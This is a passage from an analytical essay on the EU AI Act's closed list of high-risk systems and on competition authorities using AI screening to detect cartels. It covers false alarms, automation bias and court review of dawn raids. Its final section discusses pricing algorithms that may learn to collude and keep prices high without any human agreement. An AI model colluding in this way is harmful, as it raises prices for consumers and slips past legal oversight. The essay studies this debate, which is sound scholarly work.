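The final Act kept the closed list but exempted systems that match a listed use and pose no significant risk. Article 6(3) exempts systems that perform narrow procedural tasks, improve finished work, or only prepare a human assessment. It also exempts systems that look for deviations from earlier human decisions, as long as they don't replace or influence the human assessment without proper review. The provider judges whether its own system qualifies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, simplified the registration of exempt systems, but providers must still register them and document their reasons.

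The exemptions let providers take harmless systems out of the high-risk class, but they don't fix the problem De Cooman identified, which is that the list omits some dangerous systems. No authority can add an unlisted system to the class, however dangerous it is. Even if a national regulator found that the video app's recommender harmed people as badly as a faulty credit score, the regulator could not impose the high-risk requirements.

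The July amendments also narrowed the high-risk class for AI in regulated products. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only improves performance or convenience does not qualify. This gives companies some power to decide what counts as a safety component, though under the Act a system's purpose also depends on their advertising and instructions.

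The same amendments contain some of the best evidence for De Cooman's argument. Apps that produce fake nude images of real people were already dangerous under the original Act, but they were subject to at most transparency duties and so ranked below high-risk systems. The amending regulation describes the risk from such systems as "severe" and bans them if they depict people without consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

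The regulation also cites software that assesses applications for public permits and licences as an example of a system that is not classed as high-risk but whose bias can restrict people's rights. It allows developers to process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to find and correct such bias, but this permission does not require them to look for it.

Defenders of the Act can point out that the legislature added rules for general-purpose models before it adopted the Act, and that it responded to the fake nude images. But in both cases it had to change the text of the law, which takes much longer than applying a general test to a new product.

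The list still has little practical effect because the high-risk requirements will not apply to Annex III systems until 2 December 2027, or to AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament research service's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The requirements were delayed partly because the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Those bodies published their first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, in October 2026. Until the requirements apply, nobody can compare how well the Act protects people from listed and unlisted systems.

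The European Commission has tried to make the classification clearer. On 19 May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline, it published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which give examples of systems that do and do not count as high-risk. The draft has separate documents on general principles, regulated products and Annex III, which supports De Cooman's complaint about complexity.

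The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) notes, in its part on general principles, that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), but it does not seem to have appeared by early December. The final guidelines may settle doubts about the existing categories but cannot add a new one.

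### Should the class be larger or smaller?

Ebers (2024), another legal scholar, also criticises the Act for its closed categories and its limited use of evidence. But several of his other criticisms are arguments for a narrower law. He objects that the Act lacks a risk-benefit analysis, defines AI too broadly and duplicates duties that companies already have under other laws. He recommends basing the high-risk categories on evidence and a comparison of risks and benefits.

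A risk-benefit test might justify taking exam-marking software off the list if trials showed that it made fewer mistakes than teachers and treated groups of students more equally. De Cooman's argument, by contrast, concerns the systems outside the list and gives no reason to remove one that is already there.

The same test could put recommenders on the list if researchers showed that they did enough harm. So a lack of evidence does not by itself favour a longer or a shorter list. De Cooman has good grounds for saying that unlisted systems may be dangerous, but the case for adding a particular system must rest on evidence about that system.

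A more radical criticism is that no list can protect people well enough. *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* argues that the Act protects human rights less effectively because it moves away from the GDPR's rights-based approach. Grozdanovski and De Cooman similarly called the 2021 proposal a "flawed or incomplete rights-based approach" in their slides because it gave citizens no rights.

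Even in the final Act, the right to an explanation under Article 86 covers only decisions that rely on a high-risk system listed in Annex III. An applicant for a public permit therefore generally cannot use it, unless the software falls under one of the listed uses.

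## Can competition authorities rely on AI to find cartels?

*Outsmarting Pac-Man with Artificial Intelligence* (De Cooman, 2023) cites estimates that competition authorities catch only about 15% of cartels, a figure that has barely changed since 1991. The estimates are rough because nobody can count the cartels that stay hidden.

More than 90% of the European Commission's cartel investigations start with a leniency application, in which a cartel member confesses and hands over evidence. The first member to confess escapes the fine. De Cooman (2022), in *Without Any Prejudice?*, explains that leniency cannot work alone because companies confess out of fear that the authority will find the cartel anyway, or that another member will confess first. Suppose a cartel earns a company €100 million and the fine is €400 million. With a 15% chance of detection, the expected fine is €60 million, so joining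 the cartel is still profitable. The chance would have to reach 25% before the expected fine matched the profit.

Yet the European Court of Auditors reported in 2020 that the Commission was opening fewer cases on its own initiative. The Commission had less capacity to monitor markets, and cases had become more complex. Screening software could make detection a real threat to cartels again.

The title of the 2023 article comes from the economist Maarten Pieter Schinkel, who compared a cartel to Pac-Man. Pac-Man eats consumers' money while the ghosts, the competition authorities, chase him. A player who learns the ghosts' routines can avoid them.

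### Learning from the cartels that got caught

Some screens look at market structure, such as whether a market has few sellers and is hard to enter. Others look at behaviour, such as prices that hardly vary or market shares that never move. With machine learning, an authority trains a system on past cases labelled "cartel" or "competition", and the system learns which patterns separate the two. Public tenders suit this method best because EU transparency rules make so much data about them available.

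A flag from a screen gives an authority reason to investigate, but it does not prove that a cartel exists. Competitors may raise prices at the same time because they all pay more for fuel. In its 1993 *Woodpulp* judgment, the Court of Justice held that parallel conduct proves collusion only if collusion is the only plausible explanation.

The first of the three problems De Cooman identifies is the training data. Its examples of cartels include only those that authorities have caught, mostly through leniency applications. Cartels whose members never confess may behave differently and may be the most successful. The examples labelled "competition" are unreliable too, since some may be undetected cartels.

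Companies often form cartels when prices are falling, so an authority might screen for that pattern. But the companies that fixed the price of animal feed phosphates set up their cartel when prices did not fit that pattern, so the screen would have missed them. The UK's competition authority had a more basic problem with a tool it gave to public buyers. It had trained the tool on only about 100 tenders, and each buyer ran a separate copy, so what one copy learned did not improve the others.

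Screening can also reinforce its own gaps. If an authority investigates only flagged markets and retrains the system on the results, the system never gets data on cartels elsewhere. De Cooman suggests giving the system's earlier recommendations less weight in later training. Investigating a few unflagged markets at random would help more, because it would produce new information.

Newer research supports much of this. Hermstrüwer and Imhof collected nearly 30,000 bids from cartel cases in six countries, trained models on all but one jurisdiction and tested them on the one left out. The models classified nearly 90% of Finnish bids correctly without any Finnish training data. But Japanese tender rules set upper and lower limits on bids, which squeezes honest bids together and makes them look collusive. On a school milk cartel in Ohio, the models did worse than chance. An authority can use data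 from abroad if the markets and tender rules are similar. But the test data came from documented cartels, so the results don't show how well the models would find the kinds of cartel that escape detection.

Even an accurate screen gives mostly false alarms when cartels are rare. In this illustrative example, 20 of 1,000 markets contain cartels. The screen catches 90% of the cartels and wrongly flags 10% of the other markets:

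| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets with a cartel | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Markets without a cartel | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

The screen classifies 900 of the 1,000 markets correctly, but only 18 of the 116 markets it flags, about 16%, contain cartels. An authority can improve this share by narrowing the search first. If it could pick out 100 markets that still contained all 20 cartels, the same screen would give 18 correct flags and 8 false ones, so about 69% would be correct.

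De Cooman accepts that false alarms are a serious drawback but compares screening to a thyroid ultrasound. The scan finds a lump, and a biopsy then shows whether it is cancer. The comparison works if the authority follows a flag by examining more data, but less well if the next step is a raid.

### Can a flag justify a raid?

In a "dawn raid", officials arrive unannounced at a company's offices to search for evidence. Before ordering a raid, the Commission must have information that gives it "reasonable grounds" to suspect an infringement. Its decision ordering the raid must give reasons, including what it suspects and which markets are involved. If a court annuls the decision, the Commission cannot use the evidence it found.

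The Commission must describe the scope of an inspection clearly and, as a separate test, have reasonable grounds for that scope. In the *Nexans* case, it ordered an inspection covering all electric cables. The General Court, the EU's lower court, found the description clear enough but held that the Commission lacked reasonable grounds for such a wide search.

The second problem De Cooman identifies is that some AI systems are opaque. If officials cannot tell which factors produced a flag, they cannot explain it to a judge. He expects the courts to reject a decision that amounts to "the AI system said so". In *HeidelbergCement* (2016), the Court of Justice annulled a Commission request for information because the reasons given were "excessively succinct, vague and generic".

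However, a screen's error rate matters as much as its opacity. A judge might accept an unexplained flag from a system whose flags are nearly always right. In the example above, even a fully explained flag would be wrong five times out of six. An authority that wants to rely on a screen should therefore be able to say what share of the screen's flags were correct.

Opacity is also a smaller problem than De Cooman suggests. Hermstrüwer and Imhof use a technique that calculates how much each factor contributed to a flag. An official could then write, for example, that a company's bids were unusually close to its rivals' over five tenders. A judge could check that, though it would not show that collusion caused the pattern.

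The General Court ruled on a simple form of screening in *Michelin v Commission* in July 2025. The Commission had searched several hundred thousand earnings calls, in which companies discuss their results with investors. According to LexBlog, it looked for two-word combinations that might signal pricing plans to competitors, and officials then reviewed the results by hand. The case began with this routine monitoring rather than a complaint, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Court Judgment Reveals the Extent of European Commission Market Surveillance*. The Commission raided Michelin and other tyre makers in January 2024.

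The court accepted the method and rejected most of Michelin's arguments. But it annulled part of the inspection decision because the Commission lacked sufficiently serious evidence for some of the period it wanted to investigate (Clifford Chance, 2025).

The judgment shows that screening followed by human review can justify a raid. Noerr's *AI-assisted analysis of companies' public communications triggers EU Commission's antitrust dawn raids* describes the screening as AI-assisted, but it was a word search, which is easy to explain, and the Commission could point to the statements it found. The judgment doesn't settle De Cooman's harder case, in which a model flags a company for reasons nobody can identify and a judge would have much less to review.

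Giving reasons can also help cartels avoid detection. Executives now know that phrases such as "we want to send a signal" attract attention, and they can choose others.

### Would a second official catch the error?

The third problem is automation bias. De Cooman (2024), in *Whose Bias Is It, Anyway?*, compares it with the human errors that AI might correct. One is "noise", or random variation in judgement. An official may decide the same case differently when tired, and two officials may treat similar cases differently. Another is tunnel vision, in which investigators who have spent months on a case notice mainly the evidence that supports it. Tunnel vision is a greater risk at the Commission, which both investigates and decides cases.

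Software doesn't get tired or stop looking at the first plausible explanation. De Cooman accepts that it could make the choice of cases fairer. But when it flags a suspected cartel, officials who reject the flag have to explain why, while those who follow it can cite the flag as their justification. They may then interpret all later evidence in light of the flag.

De Cooman says officials will trust a system that is "more often right than wrong". The screen in the false-alarm example classifies 90% of markets correctly, so an official might assume that 90% of its flags are right, when only 16% are.

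De Cooman thinks it is not enough for the AI Act to require that overseers be aware of automation bias. In a French companion article in *Nomos et Paideia*, he argues that training officials and setting rules for developers will not work without a check by another person. He therefore proposes a four-eyes principle, under which a second official must approve both the decision and the reasoning behind it before the decision takes effect.

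De Cooman takes as his example the Belgian competition authority, which has separated investigation from punishment since 2013. One part, the Auditorat, opens investigations, gathers evidence and drafts a decision. Another, the Collège, decides whether to impose a penalty and can replace the Auditorat's reasons with its own. De Cooman proposes that the Collège also check how the Auditorat used its screening software.

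He considers it unrealistic to split the Commission in the same way. Instead, he would give the task to its Hearing Officer, who is independent of the investigators and already protects companies' procedural rights.

In the Belgian version, the Collège normally takes over when the investigation is finished, but a check on a flag is most useful before a raid. If the Collège approved the raid, it would have taken a view of the suspicion before judging the case and could become committed to that view, which the separation is meant to prevent. The Hearing Officer avoids this problem because someone else decides the case, but would need technical help to question a statistical model.

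De Cooman argues for a second official on the grounds that a similar problem calls for a similar solution. This is convincing for tunnel vision, because someone who has not worked on a case has no stake in it. It is less convincing for automation bias, which comes from trust in the machine, because a newcomer may trust it just as much. The second official may also check less carefully because the first has already approved the flag. De Cooman cites three studies of whether teams or aircrews do better than individuals in his footnotes, but he does not discuss their results.

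The authority could reduce the risk by having the second official examine the bids and write down a view before seeing the system's score. It could also mix known false alarms into the files and count how many the official approved. De Cooman says authorities should demonstrate that their officials do not rely too much on the software, and this would provide some of that evidence.

### Does the AI Act cover cartel screening?

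The 2021 proposal was "without prejudice" to EU competition law, which suggests that cartel screening fell outside it. But its Annex III included some systems that law enforcement authorities use to predict criminal offences. De Cooman argued in 2022 that screening software would therefore be high-risk wherever national law made cartels a crime. He found wide differences:

| Status of competition breaches in 2022 | Examples |
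|---|---|
| Any breach is a criminal offence | Ireland, Denmark, Estonia, Greece, Slovenia |
| Bid rigging is a criminal offence | Belgium, Germany, Italy, Spain |
| No breach is a criminal offence | Finland, the Netherlands, Sweden |
| EU law states that fines are not criminal | The Commission's own cases |

An Irish authority would have to meet the Act's requirements for data quality and human oversight, while a Dutch authority could use the same software without meeting them, even though the Act is supposed to harmonise national rules.

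De Cooman considered a solution in which the AI Act would use the European Court of Human Rights' broad meaning of "criminal". The Court decides for itself whether a penalty is criminal, based on its label in national law, the nature of the offence and the severity of the punishment. It has treated competition fines as criminal even where national law calls them administrative. Under this meaning, the AI Act would cover cartel screening in every member state.

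He concluded that it probably does not. The court distinguishes the "hard core" of criminal law from its periphery, where it places competition law. The proposal also excluded systems for administrative tax and customs proceedings from the high-risk category, although some tax and customs penalties belong to the same periphery. De Cooman conceded that this exclusion could support the opposite conclusion, since the drafters could have named competition law as well. He asked the legislature to clarify the point.

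The final Act did not do so. It still refers to "criminal offences" and excludes administrative tax and customs proceedings, but has no matching exclusion for competition authorities. However, most of the law enforcement uses in Annex III concern individuals, such as predicting whether someone will offend, profiling suspects or using lie detectors. Another listed use is evaluating the reliability of evidence in criminal cases. Software that compares companies' bids does not fit these uses easily, even in Ireland.

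The national divide therefore seems narrower than De Cooman feared. A tool that profiles individual sales managers for signs of bid rigging could still be high-risk in Ireland but not in the Netherlands. The 2021 wording similarly focused on individuals, which De Cooman noted but gave little weight.

De Cooman returned to the subject in his Dublin paper of June 2026, which links the Act's concept of a criminal offence to automated competition enforcement. The paper is unpublished, but its main title, *Harmonised, yet Fragmented*, suggests he still sees a divide under the final Act.

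In the Pac-Man article, De Cooman advises authorities and developers to adopt the Act's requirements voluntarily. He doubts that companies will follow voluntary codes, but his advice is more realistic for authorities. An authority has no competitors that could save money by ignoring the requirements, and it risks losing its evidence if a court annuls a raid.

The threat of a lawsuit discourages only some errors, though. A company can challenge a raid based on a false alarm, but nobody goes to court over a cartel that the authority never noticed. Biased training data cause authorities to miss cartels, so the threat may lead them to document their flags better but gives them little reason to improve the data.

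### Do pricing algorithms collude by themselves?

Some lawyers worry that companies' own AI could collude without human help. Suppose two petrol stations use software that learns to set prices by trial and error. Each program learns that the other matches every price cut, so both keep prices high. Drivers pay more, but nobody has made an agreement. EU law prohibits cartels only where there is a "meeting of minds", so the stations might not have broken it. Screening software could correctly flag their prices, but the authority could still have no case to prosecute.

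In *A tale of obsession*, De Cooman (2025) asks whether this kind of collusion is the "white whale" of competition law. He argues that nobody has observed it in a real market after ten years of research, and that the theoretical and experimental evidence is limited. He thinks it is too early to conclude that existing law is inadequate, though he does not deny the risk.

Some of his Liège colleagues reached a similar view in *Pricing Algorithms Aren't Colluding, Yet* (ProMarket, 2023). They found that several longstanding problems still kept algorithms from learning to collude, and they advised lawmakers to stay alert without overreacting.

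Others are more worried. The American Antitrust Institute (2025) points to growing research suggesting that machine learning makes pricing algorithms especially prone to collusion in markets with few sellers. Doerr (2025), in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, considers such collusion feasible and increasingly likely, but argues that existing law can deal with it. De Cooman also sees no need for new law yet, but because he considers the evidence too weak.

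A senior Commission official said in July 2025 that several cartel investigations involving algorithmic pricing were under way, according to Mondaq's *Europe steps up antitrust enforcement against algorithmic pricing*. The UK authority is screening for coordination by algorithms, as Loyens & Loeff's *Heightened antitrust scrutiny of algorithms and AI* reports. These efforts do not show that algorithms collude by themselves, because companies can also agree to fix prices and use software to carry out the agreement, which existing law prohibits.

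The lack of observed cases is weak evidence of safety. High prices set by colluding algorithms can look like they have an innocent cause, and outsiders rarely see the code. De Cooman's own Humpty Dumpty argument applies here, since finding nothing is reassuring only if the search would have revealed the danger. He is right that lawmakers need better evidence, but they may not get it by waiting.

He proposes to gather it in regulatory sandboxes, where companies test their pricing algorithms under an authority's supervision. But an algorithm may keep prices high only when it interacts with a rival's, so the authority would have to test competitors' algorithms together, without letting the companies learn each other's pricing strategies. Companies that suspect their software of colluding also have the least reason to volunteer, so an authority would probably need the power to demand pricing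 data and code from them.
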